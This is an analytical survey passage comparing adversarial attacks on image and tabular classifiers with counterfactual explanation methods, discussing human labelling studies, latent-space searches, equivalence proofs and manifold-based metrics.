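The rates differ widely between digits. Song and colleagues requested 1,000 images of each digit for each certified classifier. For most digits, people saw the requested digit in more than 85% of the images. For the digit 1, they saw it in only 48.3% of the images made for the Raghunathan classifier and 57.3% of those made for the Kolter and Wong classifier. The 1s make up a tenth of all the images but nearly 40% of the rejected ones. Without them, the overall rates would be about 91% and 92%.

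Song and colleagues don't report what people saw in the other 517 and 427 images of a 1. For their targeted attacks, they print samples with the workers' labels but give no totals. For the certified classifiers, they label the samples with the classifier's predictions, so we can't tell from those labels whether people saw a 7, a 4 or nothing.

An image that both people and the classifier label as a 7 is not an attack, and one that people can't label is outside O. But if people see a 7 and the classifier outputs 4, the image is in A_u, even though Song and colleagues count it as a failure. If a majority vote decides the label, the published success rates are therefore a lower bound on the share of images that meet the definition.

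A stricter rule would lower these figures a lot. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest to fool classifiers that sort birds from bicycles, in which an attack counts only if every judge agrees that the picture is unambiguous. All five workers agreed on only around half of Song and colleagues' images, with some variation between datasets, so at most about half could qualify under that rule.

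The rejected images on which people and the classifier agree are the ones most like counterfactual images, so someone looking for realistic class changes would keep them and discard the successful attacks. Suppose a search starts from a generated 1 and ends at an image that both people and the classifier call a 7. Comparing the two images could show an engineer which added stroke leads the classifier to label the image a 7. The explanation would be imperfect, because the search doesn't try to stay as close as possible to its starting image and never checks that the classifier labeled that image correctly.

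We can only guess why the digit 1 is so different. A 1 is a single stroke, so there may be few ways to make it look unusual without turning it into another digit. If a classifier handles nearly all ordinary 1s correctly, the search may have to use codes for which the generator no longer draws a 1.

### Classifier errors and generator errors

The search doesn't distinguish between these cases. L₀ falls just as much whether the classifier mistakes a good 1 for a 7 or the generator draws a 7 when asked for a 1. In an appendix, Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is more likely to be at fault.

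Their argument compares how strongly the two networks react to small changes in their inputs. They begin with a random linear function that turns m numbers into n numbers. Its weights are independent of one another and no larger than K in absolute value. If no input changes by more than ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

4εK √( m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n ) + εKm

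The bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks, down to a floor of εKm, as the number of outputs grows. For the same ε and K, it is therefore smaller for a generator, which turns a short code into many pixels, than for a classifier, which turns many pixels into a few scores. In an illustrative case with a code of 100 numbers, a picture of 784 pixels, 10 classes and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 112εK for the generator and 1,610εK for the classifier. Song and colleagues conclude that a small step in the code is more likely to change the classifier's answer than to change what the picture shows.

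They call their assumptions relatively strong and admit that they haven't proved the result for non-linear networks. They treat each network as linear near a given input and its rates of change as independent random numbers. Independence is implausible for a generator, because neighbouring pixels change together when a stroke gets thicker. Comparing two upper bounds is also weak evidence, since the classifier may be far below its upper bound.

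The measure of change is a problem too, because a small average change per pixel can still alter the digit. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of 784 pixels. The argument is also based only on the sizes of the networks, which are the same for every digit, so it doesn't explain why people accept over 90% of the 8s but only about half of the 1s.

The ordinary error rate of each network also matters. If a generator draws the wrong digit for 2 requests in 100, and a classifier misreads 1 legible digit in 100, about two thirds of their disagreements come from the generator's errors. This share rises as the classifier improves.

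Dunn and colleagues' data allow a rough check of Song and colleagues' prediction that the classifier would be at fault more often than not. They generated digits with an ordinary class-conditional GAN, not trained to attack, and kept those that a Kolter and Wong classifier assigned to a different class from the one requested. People saw the requested digit in 66% of these. When the researchers kept only images that the classifier assigned to one chosen wrong class, the figure was 58% on average. The prediction held, but by a modest margin. After Dunn and colleagues retrained the generator to fool the classifier, the figure rose to 80%. Training a generator to attack evidently doesn't have to make its labels less reliable, though theirs also had to keep producing realistic digits.

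### Ordinary mistakes

A_u contains every realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, including images that nobody designed to fool it. The adversarially trained MNIST network gets 98.4% of test digits right, so about 160 of the 10,000 digits in the standard test set are unrestricted adversarial examples, apart from any that people can't read. The same network without adversarial training gets 99.5% right, which leaves about 50. Adversarial training is a defence against small changes, but by this definition it roughly tripled the number of adversarial examples in the test set.

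Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which an attacker submits unaltered images and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. They found that every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it, and that many had made it easier by raising the ordinary error rate. They see this as a reason to doubt research on small changes to images. It could equally be an objection to Song and colleagues' definition, since a term that covers every mistake doesn't distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary errors.

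There are several ways to narrow the definition. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker intentionally designed to cause a mistake, which again makes the definition depend on intent, as Freiesleben wanted to avoid. Wang and colleagues restate the unrestricted definition to require that a nearby code produce an image the classifier gets right. This excludes most ordinary errors, but whether an image qualifies now depends on the generator. They also say that the unrestricted set still includes norm-bounded examples, but this no longer follows, because the generator may be unable to produce a photograph with noise added. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation, requires a reference image, so it excludes Song and colleagues' own attack.

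Others accept a definition this broad. Brown and colleagues count misclassified images that someone finds by trial and error, because they want classifiers that never make a confident mistake, whatever the cause. Song and colleagues seem to agree, since a figure on their conference poster has the caption "Unrestricted Adversarial Examples in the wild". *Defuse* (2021) uses such images to find and correct a classifier's errors, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether an attacker was involved. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that, for small changes, adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images are the same phenomenon.

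The broad definition seems right as a description of what a safe classifier must avoid. But it also means an attack has to do more than produce a member of A_u. Goodfellow, who co-authored the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of it. He thinks that, for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Song and colleagues' search does well at finding errors easily. It produced 1,000 candidate images for each digit on request, and the targeted version lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the classifier gives.

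It is less clear whether generating images from scratch also finds a different kind of mistake. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors tended to lie near that boundary, where people also find the images hard, while adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Keeping the adversarial search on the data manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and the rest looked like ordinary errors on hard images. A good generator imposes much the same constraint, so one might expect Song and colleagues' images to be mostly hard digits.

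The transfer results suggest the opposite, at least for MNIST. Hard digits should cause errors in several classifiers, but the same architecture without adversarial training classified 95.1% of these images correctly. However, the majority vote had already removed many of the digits that people found hardest. The GAN was also far from perfect, so some of the images may have been off the manifold.

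## An attack and an explanation method that run the same search

The attack in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) starts from a real picture and estimates the code that reproduces it. It then looks for the closest code whose image gets a different classification, whereas Song and colleagues' later attack doesn't look for the nearest image that fools the classifier. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) proposed almost the same search as a way to tell people what would have got them a loan. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods and proved that, under certain conditions, they have the same objective.

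### Natural adversarial examples

Zhao and colleagues train a GAN on unlabelled pictures, and then a second network, the inverter, which estimates the code that would produce a given picture. If g is the generator, I the inverter and f the classifier, the attack on a picture x looks for

the code z closest to I(x) such that f(g(z)) ≠ f(x)

They call the picture g(z) a natural adversarial example. The condition only requires the classifier's prediction to change, so the definition would also fit a counterfactual, with distance measured between codes instead of pictures.

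The program randomly samples 5,000 codes very close to I(x) and runs the classifier on the resulting pictures. If the prediction never changes, it samples slightly further out, and repeats this until some pictures get a different prediction. It then returns the one whose code is closest to I(x). A faster version starts with a wide range and narrows it, which takes about a quarter of the time. Neither version is certain to find the closest code, but both need only the classifier's predictions, so they also work on classifiers that have no gradient, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

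On MNIST, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet, a small neural network, classify it as a 3. Zhao and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell churches from towers in small colour photographs. To turn "church" into "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings, and in one case changed a tree into a tower. To turn "tower" into "church", it changed a woman in front of the Eiffel Tower into a building. These edits show what the classifier responds to, but they are odd examples of an attack, because a picture in which a tree has become a tower does contain a tower, and the classifier may well be right.

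They were interested in explanation from the start. They complain that ordinary adversarial noise doesn't explain why the classifier changed its answer, and they present their own pictures as insights into its behaviour. In an experiment with Google Translate, they searched for an English sentence close to the original whose German translation contained the word "stehen" (stand). The search changed "sitting on the sidewalk" to "stand on the bench". The translation was correct, and they put "adversary" in quotation marks when discussing this example. They suggest that such sentences could help a German speaker learn English.

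### The same search for loan applicants

C-CHVAE, a method by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, works on tables of personal data. It uses a variational autoencoder instead of a GAN and an inverter. A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses a person's data into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the data from that code.

One reason to search over codes is that tables mix numbers with categories, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between a nurse and an electrician. C-CHVAE measures the distance between codes instead. Searching over codes should also produce more realistic explanations. In an invented example, a 22-year-old without a college degree has been refused credit. She could change the decision by cutting her card debt from $5,000 to $3,500 and raising her savings from $200 to $600. She could also change it by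 raising her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 and paying off three of her five other loans, but hardly anyone like her earns $10,000 a month. A decoder that has learned what applicants look like should mostly produce suggestions of the first kind.

C-CHVAE also has protected features, such as age, which the explanation mustn't change. Write xᵖ for these and xᶠ for the rest. The method looks for the smallest change δ to the code such that

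f(g(I(x) + δ), xᵖ) ≠ f(xᶠ, xᵖ)

where I is now the encoder and g the decoder, which rebuilds only the features that may change. The encoder takes the protected features into account, so the search looks among people who resemble the applicant in those respects.

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci say that counterfactuals don't fool a classifier in the classical sense, because people have to make a real effort to get the new prediction. But the new prediction can still be wrong after that effort. Freiesleben's loan applicant could adopt two more pets to change the bank model's prediction, and she might be no more likely to repay.

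### The proof and its conditions

The equivalence result, Proposition 1, requires both methods to use the same generator and the same inverter, and it requires that there be no protected features. The proof takes three steps:

1. With nothing protected, xᶠ is the whole input x. C-CHVAE then looks for the smallest δ such that f(g(I(x) + δ)) ≠ f(x).
2. Zhao and colleagues' attack looks for the z closest to I(x) such that f(g(z)) ≠ f(x).
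3. Write z as I(x) + δ. The distance from z to I(x) is then the size of δ, and the condition on z becomes the condition in step 1. Both methods minimise the same quantity over the same set of codes.

This is only a change of notation, so the conditions are the main thing to compare. In practice, Zhao and colleagues use a GAN for images, while C-CHVAE uses an autoencoder for tables. A GAN and an autoencoder trained on the same data will arrange their codes differently, so the nearest code in one may not correspond to the nearest in the other. But either method could use the other's generator.

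Protected features matter more, because they exist for the person who receives the explanation. Someone who can't change her age can't act on advice to be younger. Still, protected features don't clearly separate explanations from attacks. A fraudster whose bank already knows his age has the same constraint, and an attacker could add it to the search just as easily.

The same objective needn't lead to the same output, because both programs sample codes at random and may stop at different ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore also bound the distance between the outputs. Suppose the generator is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving the code by a distance t moves the output by at most L·t. If the attack succeeds at a distance r₁ from the original code and C-CHVAE at a distance r₂, then

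‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ L(r₁ + r₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two outputs. The two codes can't be more than r₁ + r₂ apart, since one could always travel from the first back to the original code and on to the second, and the generator stretches that distance by at most L.

This bound is weaker than it may sound because it holds for any two codes at those distances, including codes that lie in opposite directions and lead to completely different advice, and it doesn't shrink to zero when r₁ equals r₂. It also uses a single worst-case L, although latent spaces are curved, so the same step can change the output a lot in one place and hardly at all in another. The estimate of L comes from the size of the network and its largest weight. For three layers of 32 units with weights of up to 0.5 and a standard activation function, it would be 16³, or 4,096, which is far too large to be useful for features between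 0 and 1. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the bound with linear encoders and decoders, where the estimate is much smaller. They found no violations and described the bound as tight.

### How closely the outputs agree

The experiments are more informative than the bound. They use three standard datasets: Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year; COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants and a decision about bail; and German Credit, which has 1,000 credit applications. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset. They then ran attacks and explanation methods on people with an unfavourable prediction, treating every feature as changeable.

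For each person, they ranked the features by how each method had changed them, then computed the rank correlation between methods. A correlation of 1 means two methods ranked the features identically, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Besides C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples, which search over codes, they included three methods that follow the gradient to change the features directly: the counterfactual search of Wachter and colleagues, DeepFool, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The table gives averages, and the figures for the Carlini and Wagner attack are within 0.07 of DeepFool's.

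| Data and classifier | C-CHVAE and natural adversarial examples | Wachter and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and DeepFool | Wachter and natural adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
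| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Every column pairs an explanation method with an attack. Their correlation is high when both search over a generator's codes or both follow the gradient, and lower when one searches over codes and the other follows the gradient. So whether a method uses a generator predicts its result better than whether its inventors wanted to explain a classifier or attack it. The difference in correlation is small for logistic regression on Adult and large in almost every other case.

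The first column probably overstates how well the two methods would agree in ordinary use. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the attack C-CHVAE's own autoencoder, which was fair because the result they were testing assumes a shared generator. But this means they compared two implementations of one search, and they didn't run the attack with the kind of GAN that Zhao and colleagues had used. An autoencoder also doesn't reproduce its input perfectly. If it always gets someone's working hours slightly wrong, that error appears in both outputs and looks like a change that both methods made. This could account for some of the agreement, though we can't tell how much.

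### A worked example without a generator

The second column of the table also has a theory behind it, which is easy to check by hand. In this example, a classifier has two features, weights w = (3, 4), and a boundary at a score of 0. The input has a score of −5.

DeepFool takes the shortest straight-line route to the boundary, in the direction of w. The squared length of w is 3² + 4² = 25, so the step is (5/25)·(3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). This step adds 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 to the score, which puts the input exactly on the boundary. An attacker has to go very slightly further to change the answer.

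For Wachter and colleagues' method, Pawelczyk and colleagues minimise the squared gap between the score and its target, plus λ times the squared distance. (They put λ on the distance, whereas Wachter and colleagues put it on the gap.) The best change again runs along w, because any sideways movement would add distance without changing the score. Lemma 1 gives its size:

δ = m·w / (‖w‖² + λ)

Here m is the target score minus the current one. With a target of 0, m is 5, and λ = 1 gives a change of (5/26)·(3, 4), or about (0.577, 0.769). The new score is about −0.19, so the classifier's answer stays the same. With λ = 0.01, the new score is about −0.002. The change approaches DeepFool's (0.6, 0.8) as λ goes to 0, but for any positive λ it doesn't reach the boundary unless one sets the target slightly beyond it.

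The 2021 preprint of the same paper instead recommends λ* = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) and claims that this makes the two methods match exactly. In the example, λ* is 25/24. Putting this into Lemma 1 gives (0.576, 0.768) and a score of −0.2, so the input is still on the wrong side of the boundary. The mistake is in the preprint's appendix, which drops a factor of 1/λ when inverting a matrix. The resulting formula is too large by a factor of λ, and λ* is the value at which this incorrect formula reaches the boundary. The preprint also notes that λ* can be negative, which would reward the search for moving further away.

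The version published at the AISTATS conference in 2022 corrects the formula, drops λ* and states that the match holds in the limit as λ goes to 0. The theorem still holds, but anyone who implements λ* from the preprint will get counterfactuals that don't change the decision. The published version still describes λ as increasing until the score reaches its target. That is correct for Wachter and colleagues' formulation, but here λ multiplies the distance, so it has to decrease.

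The Carlini and Wagner attack also reaches (0.6, 0.8). It minimises the squared distance plus a constant c times a penalty, which for this classifier is twice the amount by which the score falls short of 0. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the change is c·w, so c = 0.2 gives a match. The match holds for more values of c than they say, because the penalty is zero from the boundary onwards and the attack still stops there with any c above 0.2.

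These results are all for linear classifiers. They apply to a neural network only where a linear approximation is good, which is one reason to expect closer agreement for inputs near the decision boundary.

### Agreement between methods and true labels

Pawelczyk and colleagues end their paper by asking, among other things, whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. Their experiments can't settle this question, because they compare the methods' outputs only with each other. They didn't check whether the altered person in the Adult data would earn over $50,000, or whether the altered applicant would repay. High agreement could therefore mean that both methods find mistakes or that both find genuine improvements. Freiesleben requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, so the results don't contradict his view that adversarial examples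 and counterfactual explanations are different, but they do show that the difference can't lie in the search.

Pawelczyk and colleagues could have checked labels on their synthetic data. They drew points from two round clouds centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and trained a logistic regression to separate them. If the clouds are equally common, the ideal boundary runs halfway between them, and a point on it is equally likely to belong to either. A counterfactual that barely crosses a well-placed boundary is therefore ambiguous, like a smudged digit, rather than a clear mistake or a clear change of class.

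The C-CHVAE paper does use true labels when it evaluates counterfactuals. One of its criteria, taken from Laugel and colleagues, is that a counterfactual should lie close to people whom the model classified correctly. Being close to them is indirect evidence that the model is right about the counterfactual too, but the search doesn't enforce this criterion.

Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge their pictures in a pilot study. They chose 20 MNIST images, two of each digit, and for each one made an adversarial picture against a random forest and another against LeNet. They collected 13 responses to each question. People thought the pictures made against the forest looked handwritten 88% of the time, compared with 71% for those made against LeNet. They chose the forest picture as the closer one to the original 87% of the time. In a separate comparison on LeNet, people judged the changes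 made by Zhao and colleagues' method more natural than those made by Goodfellow and colleagues' gradient attack 78% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues never asked people which digit they saw, so a 5 that had turned into a perfectly good 3 would pass the handwriting question. They acknowledge an "implicit assumption" that small changes to the code don't change the class, and they say that larger changes sometimes did. They add that ordinary pixel attacks have the same problem when the noise is strong.

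The assumption gets less safe as classifiers improve. On 100 test digits, the average distance between the original code and the adversarial one was 1.24 for the random forest, which gets about 90% of digits right, and 1.61 for LeNet, which gets almost 99%. Across 80 classifiers, more accurate ones generally needed larger changes. Zhao and colleagues propose using this distance to compare classifiers when no labels are available, a use that doesn't depend much on why the distance is large. One plausible reason is that a good classifier makes few mistakes near the original, so the search has to continue until the digit really changes. If so, the images that appear to fool the best classifiers are the most likely to be counterfactuals that the classifier labels correctly.

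### A latent-space attack presented as an explanation

In 2025 the borrowing became explicit. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, call their explanation method Counterfactual Attacks and describe it as, in essence, generating an adversarial example on the data manifold. They encode a photograph as a code z and repeat the step

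z ← z + η · (gradient of f(g(z)) with respect to z)

until the classifier's score for the chosen class reaches a set level. The constant η is the step size. To lower a score, they subtract the gradient instead.

The search has no distance term, so there is no λ to tune. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops as soon as it succeeds. For the linear classifier in the worked example, with no generator, this would be enough to find the nearest boundary point. Every step would run along (3, 4), and the search would cross the boundary at (0.6, 0.8), just as DeepFool does. With a real generator, the path can bend, so it is not guaranteed to end at the nearest code that changes the classifier's answer.

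On MNIST, Goldwasser and Hooker use the method to study errors. The classifier had labeled one test image of a 6 as a 0. As the search raises the score for 6, the stroke at the top left gets longer, which suggests that the classifier mislabeled the digit because that stroke was too short. This is the reverse of an attack, because the unmodified test digit is the unrestricted adversarial example and the search produces an image that the classifier labels correctly.

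For faces, they trained StyleGAN3, a GAN that produces detailed photographs, on CelebA, and explained classifiers for smiling, age, gender and attractiveness. To add words to the explanations, they used CelebA's labels for features such as lipstick and facial hair to train a simple predictor of each feature from the code, then measured how much each predictor's output changed between the original and the counterfactual. On average over 100 faces, the changes that made the classifiers rate a face as younger, more attractive or more female included more make-up and lipstick and more arched eyebrows.

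This addresses the worry that a viewer will notice one edit and miss another, but only for labelled features. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the person's hair became much shorter. CelebA has no label for hair length, so the scores didn't reflect the change, and in other cases "wavy hair" was the nearest substitute. The feature predictors are also classifiers, and they could be wrong about a code that the search has moved. StyleGAN3 also sometimes failed to reproduce the original photograph, altering the person's eyes or hair before the search began.

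Goldwasser and Hooker judged the pictures themselves and report no study in which other people labelled them. They show six smiling examples and call three obvious and three much more subtle. They rely on close inspection to say that the expression in the subtle ones has changed. If most people still saw the original expression in one of these, it would be an unrestricted adversarial example.

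## Realistic images that are still adversarial

Goldwasser and Hooker's subtle smiles raise a problem for the common assumption in research on counterfactual images that if a search changes the classifier's answer and the picture stays realistic, people will see the change of class too. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), which steers a large pretrained generator with a classifier's gradient, still makes this assumption when it aims for edits that "remain consistent with the learned data manifold". But a classifier can be wrong about a realistic picture, as every mistake on an ordinary test set shows. Staying on the data manifold therefore turns an attack into an explanation only if the classifier is also right about the pictures the search finds there.

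### Why a search over codes suppresses noise

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* that such a search stays on the manifold under certain conditions. They follow the classifier's gradient in the space of codes, as Goldwasser and Hooker later did. Their main generator is a normalizing flow, a network that can run in both directions. Every picture has exactly one code, with as many numbers as the picture has pixel values, so encoding loses no information.

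A classifier learns only from real images, so its training doesn't settle how the score should change when a picture leaves the manifold. The score may change very quickly in those directions, and a search over pixels follows them. To see what a search over codes does instead, let J be the generator's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the pixels. With step size λ, the two searches change the picture as follows:

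- search over pixels: λ∇f
- search over codes: approximately λJJᵀ∇f

The only difference is the matrix JJᵀ. Suppose pictures have two pixels, and the realistic ones fill a long strip that is very thin in the direction of the second pixel. A generator for this strip might be g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂). If the classifier's gradient is (1, 50), the pixel search moves 50 times as far across the strip as along it and soon leaves the strip. JJᵀ multiplies the gradient's second component by 0.01², or 0.0001, so the search over codes moves in the direction (1, 0.005), almost entirely along the strip.

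The theorem for flows generalises this. It assumes that real images lie within a layer of thickness δ around a surface of much lower dimension. It also assumes that the flow fits the data well, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the mismatch between two distributions) below some ε less than 1. Then more than 1 − ε of the flow's probability must lie inside the layer. As δ shrinks, the flow has to squeeze that probability into less space, so the factors in JJᵀ for directions leaving the surface go to zero.

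A second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs, but it requires the generator to be able to produce every realistic image, which is a strong requirement. When Dombrowski and colleagues used a GAN to reproduce celebrity photographs, it drew one person's arm incorrectly and changed the backgrounds more than a flow did. Bender and colleagues have since criticised spurious changes that stay on the manifold. Both theorems also describe small steps, in the limit where the thickness of the set of realistic images goes to zero. In practice that thickness is fixed, and if the gradient across the strip were 50,000 instead of 50, the search over codes would still move five times as far across the strip as along it.

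The effect is nevertheless large in one case where it can be measured. Dombrowski and colleagues placed data on a helix in three dimensions, with the upper and lower halves as the classes, and ran 1,000 successful searches over inputs and 1,000 over codes. The median distance from the helix was 2.34 for inputs and 0.01 for codes.

### What the theorem leaves out

Neither theorem involves the human label. Dombrowski and colleagues define a counterfactual as the closest realistic image that the classifier assigns to the target class with enough confidence. A realistic picture of a dark-haired woman that the classifier confidently labels blond could meet this definition. They conclude that their images stay on the manifold and "consequently exhibit semantic features corresponding to the target class", but the claim about semantic features follows only if the classifier is right about every image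 the search might reach. Their hair-colour classifier is right on 94% of test photographs, and their classifier for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays is right on 86%. The search looks for images with a high score, so it may find mistakes much more often than an ordinary test does.

One of their own examples shows a different difficulty. In an imagined dataset, every circle is twice as large as every square, and a classifier has learned to go by size. They say counterfactuals would expose this error by showing larger squares and smaller circles. A large square labelled "circle" would be a very good explanation, but people still see a square, so it is an adversarial example. It is also off the manifold, because the data contain no large squares. A perfect generator trained on those data could only turn the small square into a large circle, which would not show whether the classifier had responded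 to size or shape.

To check edits to real images without paying people, Dombrowski and colleagues used support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, as oracles. The search turned 4s into 9s, other hair into blond hair and healthy chests into ones with enlarged hearts. The oracles assigned these images to the target class more often than they did images from a search over pixels. This is good evidence that the edits do more than exploit one network's quirks, but weaker evidence about how people would label the images. An oracle trained on the same images can make the same mistakes as the network, and the X-ray oracle misclassified 30% of its test images.

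They also compared their method with REVISE (Joshi and colleagues, 2019), which also searches over codes but adds a penalty for distance from the original picture. A heavier penalty kept the result closer to the original, but the oracle then agreed with the target class less often. This would be expected if the nearest image that changes the classifier's answer tends to be one it gets wrong. The comparison also included Zhao and colleagues' attack as a rival explanation method. On a flow, whose codes are much longer than a GAN's, the attack's random search took a median of 15 minutes per image and succeeded in 438 of 500 runs.

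### Attacks confined to one class

Several years earlier, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had deliberately built attacks that stay on the manifold. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image x̃ of class y for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y' | x̃) for every other class y'

Here p is the true probability of each class given the image. This definition requires the true class to stay the same, unlike Dombrowski and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual.

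They trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class. To attack a 5, they encoded it with the encoder trained only on 5s, then changed the code to raise the classifier's loss, moving no number in the code by more than 0.3. The decoder was also trained only on 5s, so it should draw another 5. Apart from the 0.3 limit, the search is much the same as Dombrowski and colleagues'. Their generator covers all the classes, so their search can turn a 4 into a 9, whereas a search using a decoder for 5s can only find unusual 5s. Nearly the same gradient step can therefore produce an explanation or an attack, depending on which images the generator was trained on.

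One attack on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, removed the tail of an 8. Another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, removed the collar of a pullover. Anyone can see and name these edits, which adds to the evidence against using the meaningfulness of an edit to tell explanations from attacks. Stutz and colleagues found such images much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. Image quality depended on the generator, and most of their altered celebrity faces, at 56 × 48 pixels, didn't look very realistic.

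Nobody checked the labels by eye, and the construction doesn't quite guarantee that the images meet the definition. A decoder for 5s learns which pictures people produce when they write a 5, including careless ones that most readers would take for a 6. For such a picture, 6 may be the more probable class even though the decoder for 5s generated it. In Song and colleagues' experiment, people rejected many generated 1s, which is another reason not to trust the requested class.

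Stutz and colleagues also made a synthetic dataset, FONTS, so that they didn't have to approximate the manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, stretches, shears and rotates, so the correct letter is known for every image. A person wouldn't always choose the same label, since the rotation can reach 90 degrees and an H on its side looks a lot like an I with serifs. But these cases must be a small part of the data, and the attack still found misclassified letters, so on-manifold adversarial examples exist even with a perfect generator.

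The same experiments support Dombrowski and colleagues' account of noise. Stutz and colleagues took thousands of ordinary adversarial examples and found the point on the manifold nearest to each one. On FONTS, that point was almost always the original test image, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each amount. As test error fell, so did the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except on adversarially trained networks. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new data. Kindermans and Staats later came to a similar view with their artificial task.

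Using a generator keeps a counterfactual search from returning noise, but the search can still return realistic images that the classifier gets wrong. These false counterfactuals are more common when the classifier is worse, which is a problem because people most want an explanation when they suspect that a classifier is making mistakes.

### Measuring distance along the manifold

In *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) doubt that an ordinary search over codes stays on the manifold. Some codes lie far from any used to train the decoder, and equal steps in the code change the output by different amounts. Pegios and colleagues therefore give the space of codes a Riemannian metric, a rule for measuring length that varies from place to place.

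Their generator is a variational autoencoder whose decoder returns an average output μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z). They design σ to be small near the codes of training data and very large elsewhere. If J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of these two functions, the metric is

M(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The first term measures how far a step moves the output. The second penalizes steps into regions where the decoder is unsure. At each step, the search multiplies the gradient by M⁻¹, which favours directions in which M is small, and then moves a fixed distance.

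Without the uncertainty term, this keeps only the part of the pixel gradient that runs along the surface of pictures the decoder can produce. It removes something from the gradient only if the code has fewer numbers than the picture. In the strip example, the code is as long as the picture, so M⁻¹ would undo the protection completely and restore the pixel direction (1, 50).

To test the method, Pegios and colleagues made a wavy surface in three dimensions and cut a hole in it. Paths that followed the metric avoided the hole, while paths through the codes of a normalizing flow went straight across it. A flow is a continuous, reversible map from a space without holes, so some codes must map to points in the hole. This is consistent with Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem, which allows for a small part of the flow's probability to fall outside the real data, but a search can go wrong in these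 regions.

The other tests use tables of personal data. On the Adult income data, an ordinary search over codes had a flip rate (the share of cases that end with the target answer) of 99% after 50 steps, and its results were on average 0.20 from the nearest training record. With the metric, the search needed 150 steps to reach a flip rate of 97%, but the average distance was only 0.05. The ordinary search's distance had risen to 0.41 by then, though some of the increase probably came from continuing after the answer had changed. When Pegios and colleagues added a constraint on fidelity to both searches, the distances at 150 steps were closer, at 0.14 for the ordinary search and 0.09 with the metric.

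They also tried a metric based on the last hidden layer of the classifier being explained, but it did no better on this measure. With either metric, a result near a training record describes a plausible person, but that person may still earn less than the classifier predicts.

### Paths through a robust network's features

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that Pegios and colleagues' methods fail on detailed photographs because they get stuck in on-manifold adversarial regions, where images are realistic but still fool the classifier. Like Browne and Swift, but unlike Wachter and colleagues, they hold that realism doesn't distinguish explanations from attacks. But they reject Browne and Swift's view that no distance measure can distinguish them, and propose one taken from a robust classifier, which is trained to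 keep its answer under small worst-case changes to the image.

If h_k(x) is the activity of layer k of a robust network, with Jacobian J_k and N_k elements, the metric is

G(x) = Σ_k (1/N_k) J_kᵀJ_k

A small change to an image is long under this metric if it greatly alters the robust network's features. Zaher and colleagues extend the metric to the codes of StyleGAN2, the predecessor of StyleGAN3, and search for a geodesic, the shortest path between two points.

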